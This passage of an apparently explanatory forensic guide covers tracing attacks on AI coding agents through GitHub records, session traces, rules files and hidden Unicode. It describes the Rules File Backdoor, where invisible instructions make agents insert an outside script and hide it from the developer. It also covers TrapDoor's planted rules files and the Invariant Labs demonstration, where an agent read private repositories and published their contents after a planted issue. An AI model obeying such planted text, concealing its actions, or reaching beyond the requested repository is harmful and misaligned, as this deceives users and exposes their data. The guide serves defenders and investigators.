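Push events used to list the individual commits as well. GitHub (2025) announced that it would remove commit summaries and trim pull request events from October 2025. Mockus (2026) found no commit lists in the 2026 records in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*. GitHub said the change involved no loss of data because its main API still supplies the details, but the API is little help to an investigator once someone has deleted the material.

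Anyone who knows a commit's hash can often open it at the project's web address, even after the branch, tag or fork that contained it is gone. Leon demonstrated this in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* by committing code to a fork, deleting the fork and reading the commit through the original project. Leon's team found 40 working API keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories from one AI company.

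Commits also drop out of view after a force-push, which replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched the archive for force-pushes since 2020 by looking for push events with an empty commit list, and concluded that GitHub appears to keep the discarded commits forever. The list is empty because moving a branch back to an earlier commit adds no new commits, as Truffle Security's *How to scan force pushed commits for secrets* explains.

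That search doesn't work on new records because they have no lists. An investigator can instead take the "before" and "after" hashes of a push and check whether the "before" commit is an ancestor of the "after" commit. If it isn't, as when the branch has moved back to an older commit, the push discarded the "before" commit, and the event contains its hash.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* describes how an administrator can permanently purge a commit by removing the pull requests that refer to it, clearing cached pages and deleting the unreferenced data. Any fork that contains the commit has to be cleaned or deleted first. Leon found that commits survive after a repository is deleted if at least one fork remains, so a project with no forks is more likely to vanish completely.

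When GitHub no longer has the commit, World of Code may still have it. This research archive of public repositories never deletes a commit it has collected. Mockus found that it held 53% of the 1.1 billion commits in GH Archive's push records.

### A sample query and how to read an empty result

Suppose that the colleague in the credentials example suspects an account called `suspect-account`, and that the upload took place on 16 November 2026. This BigQuery query retrieves the account's recorded public activity in the project during the week before:

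```sql
SELECT created_at, type,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.action') AS action,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.issue.title') AS issue_title,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.issue.body') AS issue_text,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.before') AS commit_before,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.head') AS commit_after
FROM `githubarchive.day.202611*`
WHERE _TABLE_SUFFIX BETWEEN '10' AND '16'
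  AND repo.name = 'example-org/web-app'
  AND actor.login = 'suspect-account'
ORDER BY created_at
```

The `FROM` line selects the daily tables for November, and the next line narrows them to seven days. This saves money, since only the first terabyte of data each month is free. GH Archive stores the details of each event in a text field called `payload`, and the query extracts the useful parts. An `IssuesEvent` with the action `opened` contains the issue as its author filed it. A `PushEvent` contains two hashes to look up on GitHub.

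The query may also return nothing, as happened in the Amazon Q case. The attacker told a reporter that they had submitted a pull request in late June. Security researcher Michael Bargury searched for activity by the known account in that repository during June, found none, and listed the missing pull request as unsolved on his blog (mbgsec, 2025). By contrast, *OSS forensics*, a guide to a forensic tool, treats a similar search with no results as disproving the claim being checked.

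Bargury's reading is better. The attacker claimed to have used "a random account", which may not have been the account in the query. GH Archive also misses events. *Missing events* (lukaszgryglicki, 2023), a bug report to the project, gives examples that include an opened issue, an opened pull request and five comments. Another contributor explained that GitHub's feed can return three pages of events at a time, but the archive's program collected only the first. Mockus found that whole hours and months are missing too.

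An investigator can test for some of these gaps. The simplest check is to search the archive for an event that definitely happened in the same project at about the same time. For pushes, an investigator can also compare hashes, because the "before" hash of each push to a branch should match the "after" hash of the previous one. If they don't match, the archive has probably missed a push. Mockus counts such mismatches as force-pushes, but GitHub defines the "before" hash as the newest commit on the branch before the push, so a force-push alone should not cause a mismatch.

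It also helps to repeat the search without the account name, and then without the repository name, because GitHub records a push to a fork under the fork's name. Searching by numeric account and repository IDs finds activity from before a rename. If these searches find nothing, investigators can conclude only that GH Archive has no matching public event for those dates.

### Commits that come from a fork

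GitHub stores a project and its forks as one network. Anyone can therefore open a commit from an attacker's fork at the official project's address, where it looks like the maintainers' work. GitHub warns in a banner that the commit belongs to no branch of the repository and may come from a fork. But a commit from a deleted branch of the official project can get the same banner, so the banner doesn't prove that the commit came from a fork.

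Attackers have exploited this. According to Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, in March 2025 an attacker used a stolen token to point a tag in reviewdog/action-setup to a malicious commit in a fork. Other projects' workflows load this component. One of those projects, tj-actions, loaded it and leaked its own token, which the attacker used to poison tj-actions as well.

An investigator can find where a commit came from by searching GH Archive for its hash across all repositories. Each push is listed under the repository that received it, whether that was the attacker's fork or the official project. If the attacker pushed several commits at once, the event shows only the newest, so the search has to include later commits that build on the suspect one. Until a push, tag or merge connects the commit to the official project, its web address shows only that it exists somewhere in the fork network.

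### The Black Hat method and its limits

Hashes and account names can lead to further evidence. In *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference, McCarthy and Cohen describe a method based on "pivoting", or using known information to find more. An investigator who has an account name can look at its public profile and keys, the email addresses in its commits and its owner's likely time zone. A reused email address or username may reveal a second account. The Git history can show how an attacker developed a payload, and the investigator can also search for deleted pull requests, commits and gists (small snippets shared on GitHub). McCarthy and Cohen point out that all of this relies on public data, so an outsider can do it without the victim's cooperation.

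Gaps in public data also limit the method. GitHub doesn't publish every event, some user profiles are private, and third-party indexes such as GH Archive are incomplete. GitHub's code search covers only a project's default branch, so it won't find a payload in an unmerged pull request.

Both attackers and defenders delete evidence. Attackers do it to hide, while defenders often have a good reason, because a malicious instruction left in place can direct more agents. After the Amazon Q compromise, AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the attacker's activity, according to The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*. Bargury examined one of the attacker's repositories a day before it and the account disappeared, and mbgsec preserves the description. Following GitHub's instructions for purging a secret also removes the record of changes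 in the affected pull requests, so the team should save that record first.

McCarthy and Cohen also treat absences as evidence, such as deleted users, deleted forks and missing workflow runs. Wiz reports that attackers frequently delete workflow logs to hide which secrets they exposed. If every run from the past month has a log except the one just before the leak, that run is worth investigating.

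A missing record proves little on its own, because records go missing for many innocent reasons. The log may have expired, or the developer may have turned off transcripts for privacy. A configuration error at GitHub kept agent sessions from appearing on an administrators' page for 12 days in late 2025, although the sessions were still in the audit log (GitHub, 2026). In October 2025, another fault delayed new audit log entries for about four hours (GitHub, 2025). Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks* also found that GitHub did not log code searches made through its API, contrary to its documentation.

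A record of a deletion is much better evidence of concealment than a missing log alone. When someone deletes a workflow run, GitHub adds a `workflows.delete_workflow_run` event to the audit log, and it similarly logs cache deletions made through its API. If the account that made the harmful change deleted the run minutes later, it is reasonable to infer concealment, though the deletion doesn't show what the run's log contained. If there is no such event and the run is older than the retention period, expiry is the more likely explanation.

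### Telling the agent from the developer

Even a complete log can list the wrong actor. Developers often give an agent their own access token, and GitHub attributes anything done with a token to the token's owner. If a planted instruction leads the agent to open a pull request, the audit log lists the developer as the actor, as it would if someone had stolen the token and used it.

GitHub's records of Copilot's agent contain the session identifier, the name of the person who started the session, and a field that marks the actor as an agent. Another company's agent that runs on the developer's laptop and uses the developer's token normally leaves none of this information.

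For these agents, the investigator needs to match the audit log with the session trace. If the log shows that the developer opened a pull request at 14:03:12, and the trace shows the agent calling its pull request tool a second earlier with the same title, that is strong evidence that the agent opened it. If a complete trace covers that minute and contains no such call, the investigator should consider whether the developer, another program or someone with a stolen copy of the token opened it.

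The audit log can help distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for the token's identifier, the type of credential and the user agent, the name a program supplies when it connects. If the developer created a token only for the agent and nobody else had it, the agent's actions are easy to identify. The user agent is weaker evidence because a program can supply any name. An IP address may distinguish a cloud agent from the developer's laptop, but a local agent shares the laptop's address.

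The author shown on a commit is also an unreliable guide to who made it, even when the name links to a developer's profile. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that GitHub creates this link by matching the email address in the commit, which someone else may have typed. The push event names the account that GitHub authenticated, but investigators still need the session trace to tell whether the agent was using that account.

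## From suspicious code back to a rules file: Cursor and Copilot

In March 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it calls the Rules File Backdoor, in which a rules file makes a coding agent add an attacker's script to a web page without telling the developer. Karliner, who reported the work, describes a file in `.cursor/rules`, the folder where Cursor looks for a project's rules. Anyone who opened the file saw ordinary advice, which SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* gives as "Follow HTML5 best practices". The file also contained further instructions, written in invisible characters that a model can read.

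The hidden text instructed the agent to add a script from an outside site to the end of every file and not to mention the script in its replies. To get past the model's safety training, the text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy.

The researchers then asked Cursor's agent to "Create a simple HTML only page". The agent produced a page that loaded the script from the outside site and did not mention this in its reply. GitHub Copilot did the same. A script loaded this way runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page, and whoever controls the outside site can change the script at any time.

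Karliner shows in videos that the attack could work in both products in early 2025, but doesn't report how many attempts it took, so its success rate is unknown. The demonstration involved no outside victim. PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, correctly labels it an exercise, but OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, calls the harm "direct and realized".

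### What the attack leaves behind

Karliner writes that the malicious code spreads with "no trace in the chat history or coding logs" to alert a security team. That is a fair description of what the developer sees in the chat window, but an investigator can look elsewhere.

The first is the code, because the agent had to write the script tag into the page, where anyone who reads the file can see it. Once the developer commits the page, Git keeps that version. The second is the rules file, which has to stay in the project for the attack to keep working. If the attacker later removes the hidden text, earlier commits still contain it.

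The session's records may also show what happened. When an agent writes a file, the tool call contains the file's text, so a full session trace includes the script tag even if the agent's reply omits it. The user who inspected Cursor's local databases in 2026 found that one logs each piece of code the AI writes. The version Pillar tested a year earlier may not have kept such a log, and Karliner doesn't describe searching Cursor's files for one.

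It may be hardest to determine which rules Cursor loaded. A trace with the model's full context would show this. Without one, the investigator has to infer it from the rules files and their conditions, since some rules apply only to files that match a pattern, such as all HTML files. This inference is weaker evidence than a trace because it can show only that the agent should have received a rule.

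### From the added line to the rules files in force

Suppose a team discovers that its `index.html` loads a script from `cdn.example.net`, an address nobody recognises. This command finds the commit that introduced it:

```
git log --reverse --oneline -S 'cdn.example.net' -- index.html
```

It lists the commits that changed how many times the address appears in the file, oldest first. `git blame` shows only the last commit to touch the line, which may have only changed the indentation.

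The next step is to establish that an agent wrote the line. A developer could have pasted it in, or an intruder could have pushed it directly, and in either case there may be no poisoned rules file. The best evidence is a session trace in which the agent writes the same line shortly before the commit.

The commit's author field can't prove whether an agent wrote the code. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, describes a campaign in which the attacker listed `claude@users.noreply.github.com` as the author of every injected commit to pass off the work as Claude Code's. An investigator who believed this could spend days searching for an instruction that no agent received.

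If an agent did write the line, the investigator needs a list of the rules files that existed when it started work:

```
git ls-tree -r --name-only 3f2a9c1^ |
  grep -E 'cursorrules|\.cursor/rules/|copilot-instructions|\.instructions\.md|CLAUDE\.md|AGENTS\.md'
```

`3f2a9c1` stands for the commit that added the script, and `^` selects the commit before it. The current files are less reliable because someone may have cleaned or replaced a rules file since then.

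The list will be incomplete if the agent loaded rules from outside the repository's history. The developer may have had an uncommitted or Git-ignored rules file. Cursor and Claude Code also accept personal rules that apply to all of a user's projects, so the investigator has to check the developer's machine as well.

Cursor can also import rules from someone else's GitHub repository. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation hosted by SuperNETs, imported rules stay synchronised with their source. Whoever controls the source could therefore change a team's rules without anyone on the team editing a file. For these rules, the investigator has to find out what the source repository contained on the day of the session.

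### Scanning a file for invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a set of invisible tag characters that correspond to the ordinary keyboard characters. Subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from a tag character's number gives the number of its visible equivalent. For example, U+E0068 becomes 68, the code for "h", and U+E0069 becomes 69, the code for "i", so the two together spell "hi".

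Text files normally use UTF-8, which stores an English letter in one byte and a tag character in four. Suppose a rules file has 612 characters of plain English, including spaces and line breaks, so it takes up 612 bytes. If an attacker adds a hidden instruction of 40 tag characters, the file looks the same on screen but grows by 40 × 4 = 160 bytes, to 772.

The investigator can detect this without a clean copy by comparing the file's byte and character counts. `wc -c` counts 772 bytes, and `wc -m` counts 652 characters. The two numbers would match in plain ASCII text. Each tag character takes three more bytes than an ordinary letter, so the difference of 120 corresponds to 40 hidden characters, provided the file contains no other non-ASCII characters.

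Attackers can also spell out text with zero-width characters. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested a method that turns each letter into eight binary digits, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1. The same 40-character instruction would need 320 of these characters and, at three bytes each, add 960 bytes.

This short Python program lists the invisible characters in any files given to it and decodes the tag characters:

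```python
import sys, unicodedata

def hidden(c):
    n = ord(c)
    return (unicodedata.category(c) == "Cf"   # zero-width, direction, tag
            or 0xFE00 <= n <= 0xFE0F          # variation selectors
            or 0xE0100 <= n <= 0xE01EF)

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    text = open(path, encoding="utf-8").read()
    for position, c in enumerate(text):
        if hidden(c):
            n = ord(c)
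            letter = chr(n - 0xE0000) if 0xE0020 <= n <= 0xE007E else ""
            print(path, position, f"U+{n:04X}", letter)
```

The list includes variation selectors, which normally choose between two styles of the same character, because attackers can also use them to hide data.

A person should read the decoded text rather than paste it into a coding agent for an explanation, since that agent may follow its instructions too. Pillar's own article contains hidden text of this kind. A link in its reference list, to a guide on hidden text, has 60 invisible tag characters (240 bytes) attached to it. They encode an instruction for a model to print some emoji and joke about getting hacked. The prank is harmless, but a developer who copied the page into an agent would also copy the instruction.

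### Whether the agent could read what the scan found

A hidden instruction in a rules file may have had no effect. Graves hid instructions in trivia questions and gave the questions to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Without a hint that anything was hidden, the models followed the hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools, and between 0 and 11% of the time when they could run Python code.

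The rates rose sharply when Graves explained the encoding to the models and let them run code. Claude Opus 4 then followed every instruction encoded in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70% of the instructions encoded with the zero-width method. An investigator who finds tag characters should therefore check which model the agent was using before treating the file as the likely cause.

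Graves's low rates without hints are hard to reconcile with Pillar's success in two products. The setting may partly explain the difference, because models are meant to follow a rules file, and Pillar's hidden text also came with a cover story. Pillar's videos may show only the attempts that worked. In a real investigation, replaying the original file with the original model would be more informative than either result.

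The session trace may also show how the agent read the text. Graves found that models which used the code tool to follow a hidden instruction typically wrote a program to decode it, for example by subtracting E0000 from each character. If a trace contains such a program, the agent noticed the hidden text. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent missed the text, since models can sometimes read the characters directly.

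### False alarms and misses

Invisible characters have many legitimate uses, so a scan of a large project will almost certainly find some.

| Character | Ordinary use | When to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which have five tag letters after a black flag | A longer run, or no flag before it |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Combining several emoji into one; letter forms in Indic scripts | Long runs, or a position between English letters |
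| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Separating parts of a word in Persian; letter forms in Indic scripts | Long runs, or a position between English letters |
| Byte-order mark (U+FEFF) | The very start of a file, where some Windows programs add it | Any other position |

Deleting all of these characters would damage legitimate text, as Graves points out, so a filter should look for the patterns that encodings produce. A single joiner between two emoji is almost certainly harmless, but a run of three hundred zero-width characters in the middle of an English sentence about HTML is suspicious.

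A rules file that passes a scan can still be harmful, because a harmful rule can be written in plain, visible words. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary-looking sentences that led agents to replace a well-known software package with one the attacker controls. In their example, the agent imports `numpy_hl` instead of `numpy`, a popular mathematics package. The attacker publishes the fake package in advance, and it runs when someone runs the generated code.

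They wrote these sentences with an automated search. A language model simulated a coding agent working under a candidate rule, and the search counted how often the false package's name appeared anywhere in the session, including the reasoning. The search then analysed why weaker candidates had failed and rewrote them. The attacker needed no access to the victim's agent, and the rules still worked on other agents and models. The detectors they tested either missed most of the poisoned files or raised many false alarms.

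Two other tricks get past a scan for invisible characters. Hyrax's *Agent instruction files are code. Review them like code* (2026) describes a Mitiga Labs demonstration in which a fake job-application exercise contained instructions in several files, including in HTML comments in its README. The scan misses these comments because they consist of ordinary letters.

An attacker can also replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. James Fuller, a contributor to the data-transfer program curl, did this to a web address in a proposed change, and no reviewer or automated check noticed (curl, 2025). In the example above, the team should therefore copy `cdn.example.net` from the page when searching for it, because a retyped address would not match one that contains a look-alike letter.

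The investigator also has to read the visible text of each rules file with the suspicious line of code in mind. A rule that recommends an unfamiliar package or web address deserves as much attention as a block of hidden characters.

### Who added the text, and where it came from

Once a scan finds hidden text in a rules file, the investigator can run the `-S` search from earlier on that file, using one of the hidden characters instead of the web address. The oldest result is normally the commit that added the hidden text.

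That commit's date may be false. Forkast reports that a compromised contributor account pushed a commit to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask project in June 2026, as part of a campaign called Miasma. The commit planted five files aimed at four coding agents and was dated 2020. An investigator who looked only at commits dated in recent weeks would have missed it.

The developer who committed the file may have copied it from somewhere else. Karliner lists forums, project templates and pull requests to popular projects as likely ways for a poisoned file to spread. Public collections of rules are another likely route, and Pillar found that hidden characters were also invisible to those reviewing submissions. Liu and colleagues took the rules for their 2025 tests from one such collection, awesome-cursorrules.

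Git can help match a copied file to its source, because it gives every file an identifier computed from the contents alone. This command prints the identifier of a rules file as it stood in commit `8b41e07`:

```
git rev-parse 8b41e07:.cursor/rules/html.mdc
```

If any version of the file in a public template has the same identifier, the two files are identical, including any invisible characters. The investigator can then repeat the search in the template's history to find out who added the text there. If the template never contained the hidden text, someone added it after copying the file or took it from a different source.

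This works even when the project began as a copy of a GitHub template. Such a project starts with a single new commit, so its commit hashes don't match the template's. A fork keeps the original history, so if the commit that added the hidden text has the same hash in the original project, the text came with the fork.

Changing even one visible word gives the file a new identifier. The investigator can then compare the decoded hidden text instead, since someone who edits the visible rules may leave the hidden text unchanged without knowing it is there.

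### The dispute over who is responsible

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it concluded that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration on 7 March, but Cursor maintained on 8 March that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

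Karliner objects that these replies absolve toolmakers of responsibility for a new kind of attack. GitHub's position has some merit for the generated code, because a developer who read the new page carefully could have seen the script. It is much weaker for the rules file, because Pillar found that GitHub's pull request pages didn't show the hidden characters, so users couldn't review them there.

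On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) partly addressed this by adding a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. In the announcement, which links to Pillar's research, GitHub advises users to open these files in an editor that highlights the hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that the characters are necessary. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) extended the warning to pages for individual commits.

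GitHub had already introduced a similar warning in 2021 for characters that change the direction of text, described in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*. That warning addressed code that compiles differently from how it looks. In the 2025 notice, GitHub mentions that AI may interpret hidden text differently from a person.

The new warning helps people who look at a file on GitHub's website. It doesn't remove the characters, so a developer who downloads the project without looking at the file there can still pass the hidden text to an agent.

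### TrapDoor

A year later, in May 2026, attackers used rules files in a real campaign. They published malicious packages that stole credentials and planted poisoned `.cursorrules` and `CLAUDE.md` files. The security company Socket named the campaign TrapDoor. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it is unrelated to an advertising fraud of the same name, which involved 455 Android apps.

Security companies found TrapDoor through its packages, not by noticing an agent behaving strangely. OSV's *MAL-2026-4283* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious software, covers the package `token-usage-tracker`. The Open Source Security Foundation's automated analysis classed it as malicious on 23 May because the package ran suspicious commands. OSV's *MAL-2026-4281* credits Amazon Inspector and the security company SafeDep with discovering a related package.

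The Hacker News lists 21 packages on npm (JavaScript), seven on PyPI (Python) and six on Crates.io (Rust), with 384 versions across the 34 packages. It dates the first activity to 22 May, but Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates the earliest package to 19 May. According to Phoenix Security, the packages that planted rules files came in a second wave from 22 May. A team looking for stolen credentials should therefore check installations from 19 May onward, even if it finds no planted files.

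According to OSV, installing one of the npm packages automatically ran a script that searched the developer's machine for passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script then wrote the two rules files into every project folder it could find, parent folders and the user's home folder. The attacker disguised the files as an "Enterprise Credential Integrity Standard" and used them to instruct Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot to run the attacker's code and spread the instructions through issues, pull requests and documentation.

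The theft therefore didn't depend on an agent. If a developer's cloud key leaked from an infected machine, the package's own code is enough to explain the leak, and a poisoned `CLAUDE.md` in the project may have played no part. The package also delivered the rules file, so investigators who stopped at the rules file would leave the malicious package installed.

The planted files leave distinctive traces because a program wrote them directly to disk. Phoenix Security recommends looking for rules files whose modification time matches no commit. OSV also lists a marker file, `~/.local/share/.p2024_integrity`, which the malware used to avoid spreading again within 24 hours. The marker file's timestamp may show when the malware last spread. However, if the developer later committed a planted file along with other work, Git would record the developer as the person who added it.

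Both accounts mention zero-width characters but describe different uses. Phoenix Security says the rules files contained hidden instructions. OSV describes a scheme for hiding instructions in the text that an infected agent writes, so that other agents would pick them up.

Phoenix Security's published search command looks for four zero-width characters in `.cursorrules` and Markdown files. It would miss tag characters and the left-to-right mark, which OSV appears to list as part of the scheme. It also skips Cursor's newer `.mdc` rules files. The Python program above detects all of these characters if the investigator gives it the right files.

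The attackers also opened pull requests to add their rules to at least six well-known AI projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and OpenHands, under the title "docs: add .cursorrules with dev standards and build verification". GitHub did show its warning about hidden or bidirectional text on these files. Socket thought the attackers were probably testing whether such files could get in through ordinary contributions. Neither Phoenix Security nor The Hacker News reports that a project merged any of these pull requests.

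No published account shows that an agent obeyed the planted instructions. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the malware hijacked Claude and Cursor, which enabled the thefts. The technical accounts don't support this, because they describe the instructions but include no session in which an agent followed them. Phoenix Security also found a document by the attackers that outlines a "Universal AI Agent Extraction Framework", which is good evidence of their intent but doesn't show that they succeeded.

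An agent that received the instructions may also have refused to follow them, as one did in a later case when an attacker replaced its CLAUDE.md. To show that an agent obeyed, an investigator would need a session trace of the agent reading a planted file and then running the fake security scan. The trace would have to be stored where the malware couldn't alter it, such as on the agent company's servers, because GitHub's advisory treats any machine that installed one of these packages as fully compromised.

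## From a leak back to an issue: GitHub's MCP server

Invariant Labs' May 2025 demonstration is useful for learning how to follow a leak back to its source because Invariant published a full trace of an agent following planted instructions. The accounts of TrapDoor don't include such a trace.

Researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a GitHub account with one public repository, a simple game called `pacman`, and several private ones containing personal projects and details about the account's owner. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat program, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. This let the agent read the private repositories and publish to the public one.

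Invariant Labs then filed an issue in `pacman`, as any GitHub user could have done. The text was in plain sight and read like a compliment. In it, they praised the project and said they regretted that the author wasn't better known. To fix this, they asked for a README section about the author, drawn from all the author's repositories, and a list of the author's other projects. They added that the author didn't care about privacy.

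The user made a routine request, asking Claude 4 Opus to look at the issues in `pacman` "and address them", according to a copy of the Invariant Labs post in the AI Incident Database. Claude went through the issues until it reached the planted one, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request in `pacman`. The pull request publicly disclosed a private project named Jupiter Star and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

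Invariant Labs presents one successful session and doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how often it would succeed. Claude 4 Opus was new at the time, and later models may resist the same text.

### What the user had to approve

By default, Claude Desktop required the user to confirm each tool call, including read-only calls. A user who kept that setting could have stopped the leak when the agent first tried to open a private repository, or later when it tried to publish the text.

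"Always Allow" removes those chances, because the program no longer prompts the user for approval. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose it and stop watching what the agent does, but doesn't say which setting applied in the demonstration. If the permission covers a tool rather than a particular repository, a user who allows file reading for work on `pacman` has also allowed it for the private projects, where the call differs only in the repository name.

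Keeping confirmations on does not guarantee protection either. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that a human should approve tool calls under the MCP specification, but that people who use agents heavily tire of checking them. An approval recorded in a trace therefore shows an investigator only that someone clicked a button, not that they noticed the name of the private repository.

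### Reading the trace backward

The table below is a simplified trace of a session like this one. The leaked details come from the demonstration, but the exact calls, their order and the repository `notes` are illustrative.

| Step | Tool call | Repository | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_issues` | `pacman` (public) | The open issues, including the planted one |
| 2 | `get_issue` | `pacman` (public) | The planted issue's full text |
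| 3 | `search_repositories` | None named | The names of the owner's repositories |
| 4 | `get_file_contents` | `jupiter-star` (private) | A description of the project |
| 5 | `get_file_contents` | `notes` (private) | The relocation plan and salary |
| 6 | `create_branch` | `pacman` (public) | A new branch |
| 7 | `create_or_update_file` | `pacman` (public) | A commit hash |
| 8 | `create_pull_request` | `pacman` (public) | A pull request number |

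An investigator would start at step 8, since the pull request is the part that somebody notices.

To find the session that created the pull request, the investigator can search all saved traces for the pull request's number or for the commit hash from step 7. GitHub returns the number when the agent creates the pull request, so it appears in the trace as the result of step 8. The number has to appear in the result of the call that created the pull request, because a later session that only read the page could also contain it. This search is more reliable than comparing times, as two sessions may have been running at once. The account name is of little help because the agent used the owner's token, so GitHub lists the owner as the author.

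A search for the whole leaked sentence can miss the tool call that read the information, because the agent may have reworded it. Searching the earlier tool results for details unlikely to occur by chance, such as the salary figure or the words "Jupiter Star", works better. Each detail needs its own search. In this trace, the project's name first appears at step 3 and the salary at step 5, so blocking access to `notes` would have protected the salary but not the name.

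Sometimes a detail appears in no earlier tool result. The trace may be incomplete, the user may have mentioned the detail, or the model may have made it up. The investigator should check the private files before reporting a leak, because a detail the model invented, such as a salary, isn't leaked data.

Everything the agent read before step 5 is a possible cause, so the order of events alone doesn't single out the issue. Finding the first call that the user's request doesn't explain narrows the search. The user asked only about `pacman`, and step 3 is the first call that goes outside that repository. By then, the context held the system prompt, any standing instructions, the request and the open issues. A bug report about the ghosts' movement gives no reason to search for other repositories, but the planted issue contains an instruction to read all of them. The pull request also contains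 two unusual items specified in the issue, a section about the author and a list of other projects.

An investigator who called every step after the issue malicious would be overstating the case, because the user had told the agent to "address" the issues. That instruction allowed the agent to change the README at a stranger's suggestion, and steps 6 and 8 would look the same for a harmless correction to the documentation. But it doesn't explain why the agent read private repositories at steps 4 and 5, or why the text at step 7 contained private details.

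A replay test would show whether the agent ever opens the private repositories without the issue. The replacement text has to go into both step 1 and step 2, because a list of issues may include the full text of each one. Invariant Labs reports no such control run, but the issue is still a very convincing explanation because the trace shows the agent reading it and the pull request closely follows its requests.

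### What each set of records can establish

Few investigators will have both a complete trace and GitHub's records. The next table shows what they could establish about this leak from the trace alone, from GitHub's records alone, and from both.

| Question | GitHub's records only | Session trace only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became public? | The pull request and its commits | The text the agent sent to GitHub | The sent text and the published text, for comparison |
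| Who opened the pull request? | The owner's account | The agent | The agent, with the owner's token |
| Where did the private details come from? | Private files that contain them | The call that returned them | The call and the exact version of the file |
| What led the agent to them? | Issues that were open at the time | The issue text in the agent's context | The issue, the account that filed it and any later edits |

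From GitHub's records alone, the owner appears to have published their own salary. That could be a mistake or the work of someone with a stolen token. Reading a file through the MCP server changes nothing in the private repository, so its history doesn't show the read. The investigator might still notice how closely the pull request matches the issue and suspect an agent. But they could report only that the issue contained a request for these details and that the owner's account later published them.

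The trace alone explains the leak much better, but it covers only the session. It can't show which account filed the issue if the tool result left that out, whether the author has since edited it, or whether the pull request is still public. Deleting the pull request's branch may leave the commit available by its hash, so the team has to treat the leaked details as exposed.

### The one-repository rule

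Invariant Labs recommends a rule that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. It compares each tool call with the later ones. If two calls both act on repositories, and either the repository name or the owner differs, the rule reports a violation. For calls *i* and *j*, with *i* before *j*, the condition is

(ownerᵢ, repositoryᵢ) ≠ (ownerⱼ, repositoryⱼ).

In the example trace, steps 2 and 4 meet this condition. A program that enforced the rule would stop the session at step 4, before any private file entered the context. It could not check step 3, because that search names no repository to compare. The search puts the name `jupiter-star` in the agent's context, and the agent could publish it in `pacman` without opening a second repository. An owner who wants to keep project names secret would have to restrict such searches separately.

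A team that has found one leak can look for others by searching past traces for the same condition, since the traces contain the tool names and arguments the rule needs. The search will also return a lot of legitimate work. For example, a developer may ask an agent to change a shared library and then update the application that uses it, or to copy a test configuration from one project to another. If a team splits its product across dozens of repositories, most sessions might match.

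A narrower search looks only for sessions in which the agent read a private repository and later wrote to a public one:

```python
READS  = {"get_file_contents", "get_issue", "list_issues"}
WRITES = {"create_or_update_file", "push_files",
          "create_pull_request", "add_issue_comment"}

def possible_leaks(calls, was_private):
    private_reads = []
    for call in calls:                       # in the order they ran
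        args = call["args"]
        if "owner" not in args or "repo" not in args:
            continue
        repo = f"{args['owner']}/{args['repo']}".lower()
        if call["tool"] in READS and was_private(repo):
            private_reads.append(repo)
        elif call["tool"] in WRITES and private_reads and not was_private(repo):
            yield call, list(private_reads)
```

For the example trace, this returns steps 7 and 8, each with the two private repositories the agent had read. `was_private` has to return each repository's visibility on the day of the session, because the owner may have changed it since. Tool names vary between server versions, so the two lists at the top need checking against a real trace.

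Some false alarms will remain, such as when a developer asks an agent to write public release notes from private code. The investigator has to read what the agent published to tell these from leaks.

Both searches miss leaks within one repository. If an agent runs in a public project's workflow and can read an access token there, an issue might lead it to post the token as a comment on that same issue. The Cline case, in which an issue title reached the release pipeline, also shows that an attacker may not need a second repository. The searches also miss data that the agent took from the developer's own disk or sent out through a different MCP server, such as one for email. They don't connect a session that saved private details in a notes file with another that published them. The narrower search also ignores writes to a private repository that the attacker can read.

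### The argument over where the fault lies

Invariant Labs says GitHub's server code is not at fault. The server fetched the issue, read the files and opened the pull request at the agent's request, and any agent connected to it could make the same mistake. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching the server, and that the system around the agent has to control where data goes.

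Others put more weight on the user's choices. DevClass observes that everything worked as designed and that developers can avoid the leak by checking what they approve. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora reports that some practitioners see the leak as ordinary prompt injection combined with an overly broad token. Arora accepts that description but still thinks the fix belongs at the agent level.

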